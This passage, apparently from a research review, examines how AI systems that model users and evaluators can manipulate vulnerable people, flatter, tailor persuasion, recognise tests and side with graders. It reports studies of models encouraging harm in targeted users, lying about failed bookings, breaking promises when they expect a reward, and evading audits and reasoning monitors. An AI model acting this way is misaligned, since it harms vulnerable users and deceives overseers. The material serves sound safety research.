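| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and likes encouragement | To encourage the user, and even explain how to do it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
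| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Every simulated user in these first runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore changed the therapy users so that most were independent and preferred sound advice, and a few were gullible or overdependent and rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

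A small calculation shows why the user model is essential to this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement earns one from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, overall approval is as follows:

| Policy | Approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.0% |
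| Encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 80.2% |

A model gains by harming vulnerable users only if it can recognise them. Otherwise, it does best by giving everyone sound advice. If it did harm vulnerable users, its developer would see only a rise of about one point in approval.

To target vulnerable users, a model must also identify them accurately. On these numbers, encouraging a user is worthwhile only if that user is more likely than not to be vulnerable, so a cue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. The experiment made such cues easy to find, because a language model had written gullibility or independence into each user's background. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the text did not call these users gullible. Real people probably give weaker cues, at least when the model has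 no memory of earlier chats.

### Safeguards that failed, and later evidence

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

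They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked everywhere. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other settings, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

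Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They call this motivated reasoning, because training had rewarded the advice and the model produced reasons to match. It did this even though it had never reasoned in writing during training.

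No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that the action-advice setting was unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it. They point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which did involve people and found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions. That finding supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't show that models target vulnerable people.

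In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later examined which training signals favour agreement, using three datasets in which people chose between pairs of responses. People preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three datasets, and often where agreement was justified. But on one public voting site, the margin reached 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morality or relationships. For the same kind of claim, people in a dataset designed to capture diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The risk of training a model to flatter therefore depends on whose preferences developers collect and on which topics.

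The same researchers also tested scoring by a language model. They asked a model to write scoring guidelines for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guideline for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when trained with guidelines that promoted such values, and in 36.9% when trained with guidelines that promoted the opposite. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to cause trouble, and guidelines for randomly chosen values had mixed effects. A developer can therefore train a model to flatter without user ratings, though the effect in this experiment was much weaker than with simulated users.

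### Why audits miss targeted manipulation

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 20 users has a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, of including none of them. For a sample of 100, the probability is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. An auditor needs to sample 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable user, and must then recognise what may be the only bad conversation in the sample.

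Standard benchmarks also often miss the behaviour, because their questions rarely contain the cues that trigger it. On tests of sycophancy and toxicity, Williams and Carroll's harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. For the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, there was no difference. A larger test won't help if all the testers write like confident professionals, because the model will treat them all well.

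A better audit would compare the model's replies to people who make the same request but differ in character. When the researchers did this with two almost identical users, one independent and one easily led, the model gave them different advice. If an auditor invents 20 vulnerable users and the model manipulates each with probability one half, the chance of missing the behaviour is about one in a million. But this only works if the auditor knows which traits to vary, and the model may have learned in training to respond to a trait that nobody thought of. The developer has an advantage because it can inspect replies to the users that the model trained on.

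### Persuading people without working out what they think

Williams and Carroll's result depends on a model recognising a type of user, a fairly crude inference. Many people who warn about persuasive AI assume a more sophisticated system, one that works out what a particular person believes and wants and then plans how to change their mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* reports three experiments in which Jared Moore and colleagues tested whether persuasion requires this ability.

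In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target doesn't know four of them and starts out preferring a different proposal. Two of the missing facts would win the target over, but the other two would lead it to choose the third proposal. Telling the target everything therefore fails, so the persuader has to select facts based on what the target knows and values.

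In one condition the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, and in the other it had to ask about them. The researchers calculated how often a persuader who revealed n facts at random would win:

P = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability that neither of the two damaging facts comes up. The bracket is the probability that both helpful facts come up, given that neither damaging one does. P peaks at 7.5% when n is 6, but the first experiment used a more cautious baseline of 10%.

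The target in that experiment was a bot that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. It changed its choice only if the facts made another proposal better by its assigned values, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second experiment, people played the target with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often human persuaders and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded:

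| Target | Human, had to ask | o3, had to ask | Human, shown the target's mind | o3, shown the target's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover what the target knew and valued. It asked 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5 facts. Against people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even though it asked only 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued.

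The weakness that ruined o3's results against the bot did not stop it from persuading people, which suggests that persuasion did not depend on working out what someone thinks. To check whether people had volunteered what o3 failed to ask, allowing it to choose its facts well, Moore and colleagues calculated how the bot would have responded to the facts revealed in the second experiment. When o3 had to ask, it persuaded 51% of people, but the same facts would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. Most of the successes therefore did not come from choosing the right facts for the target.

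Some of this gap has a harmless explanation. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. People with assigned values also never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. When people used their own values, persuaders could also change what the target cared about. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

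These results weaken the claim that a persuader needs theory of mind, but they don't show that knowing about the target is useless. Against the bot, o3's success rose from 6% to 65% when the researchers gave it the target's mental states. When the targets were people using their own values, it rose from 43% to 94%, but that result rests on only 23 and 18 games and was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. It seems that o3 was good at using information about a person but bad at getting it. A company that gives a chatbot a stored profile of the user supplies the kind of information that o3 did not ask for.

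o3's failure against the bot could also reflect poor planning or an uncooperative partner rather than poor theory of mind. Newer models may ask better questions, given that GPT-5 has matched people in a game that required anticipating an opponent. But such progress would add to an ability to persuade that o3 already had.

### How much a profile adds to persuasion

How useful a profile is depends on how much the best message differs from one person to another. Let f(m, u) be the effect of message m on user u. The gain from knowing the user is:

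V = E[maxₘ f(m, u)] − maxₘ E[f(m, u)]

The first term is the average effect when everyone receives the message that works best on them, and the second is the average effect of the best single message for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an audience cares about cost and half about safety. An argument moves the people it suits by 10 points and the others by 2. The best single argument then moves people by 6 points on average and tailoring moves them by 10, so V is 4. If a detailed factual case would move everyone by 9 points, V falls to 1. Tailoring then beats the factual case only if the system identifies people's concerns correctly more than seven times out of eight.

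Moore's game made V large by giving targets different values and making full disclosure fail. Ordinary political arguments seem to be closer to the second case. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and estimated how much each change to the system added:

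| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Asking for facts and evidence, not just persuasion | 2.29 |
| Choosing the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The researchers tried three ways of using information about the person, and none added more than one point. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with this information and with demographic and political details, and trained a reward model on the same data.

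The reward model in the fourth row nearly automates the choice of message. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose between.

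The most persuasive systems worked mainly by making many claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. o3 also relied on volume in Moore's game. Few people can check 25 claims during a chat, so a system can bypass their judgement without knowing anything about who they are.

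The 0.43-point figure measures only what a profile adds to a conversation. It leaves out part of what a user model contributes, because people in the comparison group also talked to the model, which could respond to whatever they wrote. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from answering a person's objections, although a conversation also leaves room for more arguments.

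A much larger figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

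This figure compares a personalised AI with an unpersonalised human, so it combines the effect of the profile with the effect of GPT-4 itself. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that finding in their *Author Correction* of September 2026 because of a calculation error. They estimate that the profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The experiment had only about 150 debates in each group, too few to distinguish a large benefit from almost none.

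The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because Hackenburg's team measured a small effect precisely and Salvi's team measured an effect of uncertain size. But the misreading has spread. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, gives 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and calls the importance of personalisation a consensus.

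Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the subject and on what the profile contains. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, in experiments with 1,788 participants, that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a suggestion that personality and moral values are more useful than demographic facts. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so using a poor user model can be worse than using none.

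People's opinion of a system is also a poor guide to its influence on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved what users thought of it but did not make it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments on charitable giving in which emotional language and personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Warmth and personal attention may therefore keep people talking even when they don't change people's decisions.

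*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer trial at Google DeepMind, tested something closer to the sleepless user's situation. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another received a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third was given no information about the person. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation did not strengthen this effect or make them accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. At first, people were less inclined to follow the personalised chatbots' advice. The version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise probably caused this reluctance.

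Over the trial, people's messages contained more and more personal information in every group, but disclosures increased faster among people whose chatbot remembered them. This analysis was exploratory, and people did not report confiding more. If the effect is real, memory helps a system collect the information it needs for a better user model. The chatbots in the trial were meant to give good advice, and after a pilot the researchers instructed them not to intensify users' emotions. A product trained to maximise return visits might use the same memories differently.

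### Stored memory and sycophancy

A system can learn from stored memory what someone believes, even if they have not said it in the current conversation, which gives it more to flatter. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts. The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts, and other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the person had done something wrong.

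Adding a memory profile raised the rate of sycophantic responses by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% without any context), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations behind the profiles had much smaller effects, of 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may have mattered more than the facts in it. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in either case, so a model can have a memory without becoming more sycophantic.

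The same study separates flattery from a subtler kind of mirroring. Models that understood a student's personality better did not side with them significantly more or less often. But two of the models moved their explanations of political issues closer to a student's views only when they had inferred those views accurately. A system therefore needs a better user model to slant an explanation towards someone's politics than to tell them they did nothing wrong.

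Memory can also distort what happened in a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. They gave models either the full conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it, then asked a related question. They counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

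Much of the problem was that the notes recorded the user's belief and left out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had challenged it, but only 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. When the user had been right, the stored belief led models to correct 72–87% of the moral answers they had initially got wrong. The models were following whatever the memory contained, which is useful only when the user is right.

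A broader comparison found a smaller average effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to suit an imaginary person. Putting that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had hardly any effect, so the models were responding to the profile's content, not just its presence. The matching profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message.

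The signals in a user's message seem to matter more than the user's profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it. In the warmth experiments, accuracy similarly fell most for users who said they were sad.

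*PersistBench* (2026) reports that five models became substantially less sycophantic without stored memories, but still failed about 30% of the tests on average. Removing memory would also mean losing its benefits, such as the better results that coding agents get from a developer's past sessions.

Developers can instead change what the memory stores and when the model receives it. Bensal's team greatly reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation or by storing a summary of the whole exchange, without making the system worse at recalling facts. Bhattacharjee's team suggests withholding the profile when a question calls for a factual correction. For example, the sleepless user might have complained that her boyfriend ignores her messages, and the chatbot might have pointed out that he works nights. If the memory keeps only her complaint, it will support her anger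 the next time the couple quarrels. Storing the reply too would give the chatbot a reason to ask whether he was at work.

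## How modelling users extends to modelling evaluators

A chatbot's only information about the sleepless user is text: her messages, her profile and whatever the company has stored about her. A safety tester pretending to be her also reaches the model as text, as does a rater comparing two draft replies. In each case, the model has to infer who is writing and what they want from the same clues, such as wording, topic and any name attached to the account. The inference that identifies a customer's needs can therefore also identify a test or a rater's preferences.

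Even poor recognition of tests can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 30% of real conversations for tests. Testers then see misbehaviour in 2% of their conversations, while real users see it in 7%.

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed how the same skill can help users and please evaluators, using language models in every role. In one experiment, a model explained a mathematics problem to another model. When the explainer knew which model it was helping, weaker models solved up to 10% more of the problems, apparently because the explanations were better structured for them. In another experiment, a model answered each question twice, with and without knowing which model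 would judge the answers. Most judges preferred the answers written with them in mind.

The researchers revealed the reader's identity in both experiments. Working it out from a single reply was harder, especially for unfamiliar models. Models named the right model family 33.8% of the time when the target was old enough to have appeared in their training data, but only 14.9% when it was newer.

### How models treat people they recognise

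Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested how models respond to recognisable people in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026). They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gives the model the email address of the user's account and can keep a memory file about the user. The researchers filled in these details for 280 identities, with 70 in each of four groups:

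- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the general public, who served as the baseline

Every identity asked the same questions, about 100 for each of four tasks, and the right response never depended on who was asking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks. The table shows how the average response to well-known people in AI differed from the baseline.

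| Task | What the model did | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own behaviour | Chose an action in a dilemma, then gave its confidence that it would really act that way | 1.4 percentage points less confident |
| Estimating its own ability | Gave its chance of solving a very hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grading | Scored another reply from 1 to 10 | 0.11 points lower |
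| Borderline requests | Answered requests that might or might not be harmful | About the same rate of refusal |

These average effects are small, although chance is very unlikely to explain the first three. Fame alone does not explain them, since celebrities from outside AI changed the model's confidence by only 0.24 points when the researchers repeated the first task with its reasoning turned off. The invented AI employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction as the well-known people did, so both the employer and the name seem to matter.

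Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model was 5.0 points less confident about its own behaviour, 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, and 8.1 points more likely to give her substantive help. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. Only 23 of the 280 identities were safety researchers, but they accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues emphasise that these results are not evidence about the people themselves, and they found no evidence that any of them had sought special treatment.

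The researchers then compared 24 models from six families on the self-prediction and grading tasks. They used Askell's identity and two invented people, each presented once as an Anthropic employee and once as an ordinary user. With Askell's identity, 22 models showed lower confidence than with the ordinary users, and 21 or 22 gave lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the reply. After correction for multiple comparisons, these decreases were statistically significant in 12 to 16 models, and no model showed a significant increase. Newer models did not consistently show larger or smaller effects.

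Using Askell may understate the effect in some models. When the researchers tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Eliezer Yudkowsky's produced the largest shifts and Askell's ranked 45th.

Newer models mention the user much less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 referred to who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The behaviour still shifted in models that rarely mentioned the user, so a monitor that only reads their reasoning would miss the shift.

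This does not mean the newer models are hiding deliberate calculations. With reasoning turned off, Claude's confidence still fell 80–83% as much, so most of the effect doesn't depend on written reasoning. A name may change an answer through association, much as an accent can change how a listener hears an argument. Written reasoning mattered more when Claude was told that an unknown user tests models for misalignment. Its confidence fell by 3.82 points with reasoning but only 1.70 without, and it mentioned the user and the possibility of a test far more often.

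Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in the settings they tested. Hedging more with an expert may even be good judgement. The researchers used tasks that had shown some effect in a pilot and dropped others that had not, including one that asked whether a transcript showed cheating. They measured responses to short, fixed questions rather than performance on important work. Detailed scoring instructions removed the grading gap in three of four cases, which suggests that developers can reduce the effect when they can specify what a good answer looks like.

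The more serious implication is that many safety tests would miss a model that behaves differently with a particular real executive, official or researcher, because the tests use invented people and companies. Ordinary tests missed the targeted manipulation in Williams and Carroll's simulations for a similar reason.

### Reporting what the judge would believe

A model can exploit how judges think without recognising any individual judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video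 correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, but the people watching see nothing wrong.

The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the AI's internal state. They can train it only on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

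Direct translator: answer = the y that maximises P_AI(y | everything the AI has inferred)

Human simulator: answer = the y that maximises P_human(y | the video)

The direct translator puts what the AI believes into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. As long as people can tell what happened, the two give identical answers, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When the tampering is too skilful for a person to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

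Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 2% of the cases in a predictable way, an honest reporter loses marks on that 2%, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets full marks. Simulation can also be easier than honest reporting. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes cases where a model can predict a person's mistaken belief before it has worked out the truth.

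Human simulation differs from flattery. Suppose raters judge whether a chatbot's account of the sleepless user's quarrel with her boyfriend is fair, but they have read only her side. A flatterer would tell her she did nothing wrong. A human simulator might criticise her if the raters would find that convincing, but it would leave out anything it had inferred about the boyfriend that they would not believe. Training a chatbot not to agree with users would therefore not remove human simulation.

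*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of this argument. It calls an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Even perfect feedback in training doesn't guarantee honesty. For example, engineers might correctly label thousands of pieces of code as working or faulty, but miss subtler faults in other code. A system trained on their labels might learn to predict either whether code works or what an engineer would say about it, and its behaviour during training would not show which.

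This second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but does not show that dishonesty is likely. It assumes that the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform equally well, whereas real training does. As with the choice between serving people's values and winning their approval, the result depends on which solution is easier to learn given what the model already knows. Better knowledge of people makes the human simulator easier to learn, because the simulator has to predict their judgements. But the direct translator also needs that knowledge to express its beliefs in terms people understand.

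ARC suspects that better training data alone cannot solve the problem, and that developers will have to train on a model's internal structure as well as its answers. Other researchers conclude that at least the systems that audit an AI should not model people.

### When the grader and the user want different things

Developers normally reward behaviour they believe users want, so a model that aims to please its grader can look just like one that aims to serve its users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader and its users. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and style guides. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double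 ones; in the other, these preferences are reversed.

They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the code that the two copies wrote. If R is the share of programs that use mainly single quotation marks, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(grader prefers double)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)), and users always prefer the opposite of the grader. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Simply stating the preferences in a prompt would be less reliable. When the researchers did so, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

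The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. They measured three features of coding style on 14 evaluations. Later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict did not involve the grader.

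The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

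| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version kept its promises most reliably when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though, according to the documents, its developers wanted the opposite. Such a model could do very well on an honesty test without being reliably honest. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, produced similar results.

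These results may not generalise far. The evidence of growth during training comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the finished o3 also received safety training. The fictional documents might have altered more than the beliefs they were meant to change, though this would not easily explain why the effect grew between versions.

The grader was also software that scores code, and the training rewarded capability rather than engagement. The study shows that a model can learn to follow its grader, but it doesn't show that the model learned this through skill with people. In a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, the user is the grader, so the model can't side with one against the other. The conflict is between what the user approves of and what is good for them, and a model that follows its grader will be sycophantic.

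### Whether recognising tests depends on social skill

The best evidence that models can learn to recognise tests without social training comes from the same o3 training run. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, graded or monitored. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included none. Longer reasoning did not explain the wider rise in remarks about scoring and oversight, since in one environment they became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

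Training on difficult tasks gives a model a reason to work out how it will be scored, whatever its social skills. Safety training can add to this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the same research with OpenAI, reports that some alignment training at least doubled how often o3 showed awareness of being tested. Such remarks were rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed cases in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and the model did not show in any of them that it knew where it had been deployed.

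Many tests are also easy to recognise because they look artificial. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

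The researchers then varied the prompts' format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and one Llama model from 0.644 to 0.491, so these models had mostly been recognising the format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found the same weakness in probes meant to detect test recognition in a model's activations, which failed when other prompts were given the format of a test.

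A model can recognise a multiple-choice question without theory of mind. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised test-recognition scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while reasoning modes made no reliable difference. But in Trott and colleagues' sample, instruction tuning did not predict accuracy on false-belief stories. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that recognising tests and tracking beliefs are at least partly separate skills.

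Format only partly explains how models distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that 12 more advanced models did so with an AUROC above 0.75 on material from 13 benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models rely less on format and more on context. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models also represented the difference internally, though the format of the prompts it compared may have revealed which were tests.

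Social skill may become more important as testers remove the obvious clues that a model is being tested. The model then has to judge whether the person seems real, for example whether a frightened teenager writes like one or whether a customer's story makes sense. A model that reads people well should be better at this, but researchers have not yet shown that it is. Recognising a test also does not determine how a model behaves. In Nayan and colleagues' study, models complied with harmful requests less often both when told that a grader would assess the response and when told that the situation was real.

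No published study appears to have isolated the effect of engagement training. To do so, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same conversations, rewarding the first for predicted return visits, the second for inferring what users feel and believe, and the third only for accuracy. They could then compare how well the copies recognise realistic tests and whether they side with graders against users. If only the first copy changed, the engagement objective would be the cause. If the first two both became better at recognising tests, the cause would more likely be the social skill itself, and training that skill for a good purpose would carry the same risk.

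Ordinary features of commercial products, such as the email address and memory file in the Transluce study, already give models a simpler way to tell testers from users. As real accounts accumulate months of history, a tester's new account will resemble them less. Testers will need accounts with equally realistic histories, or permission to test on copies of real ones.

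## The proposal to build AI that does not model people

Realistic test accounts would make testers harder to recognise, but the model would still have the knowledge of people it uses to look for them. A more radical proposal is to build advanced AI without that knowledge. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made the case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They define a human model as anything a system learns about human preferences, judgement or behaviour, even if it only predicts whether a person would approve of an outcome. Almost all practical safety research at the time, including assistance games and methods that learn a reward from human feedback, relied on such models. Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments decisive but wanted more researchers to work on systems that could be safe without human models.

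A milder version of the proposal would limit how detailed the AI's models of people can be. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie" that understands objects and technology but can represent human minds only in a restricted way. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, who avoided discussing what goes on inside the mind.

### Less independent audits

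Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities and read its designs and its arguments for them. They cannot directly measure whether a design is good, so they judge whether it looks good. If the system has learned what convinces them, it can satisfy them without designing a good network, much as a student can pass an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

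Bayes' rule shows how much the judges' approval is worth:

P(good | looks good) = gq / (gq + (1 − g)b)

Suppose 10% of designs are good, and 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones look good to the judges. A design that looks good is then good with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67. If a system that models its judges makes 50% of bad designs look good, with all else the same, that probability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 0.17. The judges would also approve 54% of designs instead of 13.5%, so the developers might think the system had greatly improved.

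In practice, a system that models people might also produce more good designs, because it could account for how far passengers are willing to walk and where they feel unsafe at night. But the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 53% to bring the probability back to 0.67. The audit could not easily confirm such an improvement, because approval rises whether the designs are better or only more convincing.

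Leaving out human models doesn't completely solve the problem. When developers see a flaw in a design, they fix it and try again, so the remaining flaws are increasingly ones they can't see. If each version were instead an independent attempt, the probability would stay at 0.67 however many designs they rejected. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this repeated fixing to have a weaker effect than a human model would, because a system that predicts approval can use its predictions on every design.

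The argument is strongest when an audit depends on people's impressions. By contrast, software that checks a mathematical proof step by step will reject an invalid proof no matter how persuasive it seems. A system might still exploit a bug in the checker, but understanding people would not help it do so.

### Bugs and manipulation

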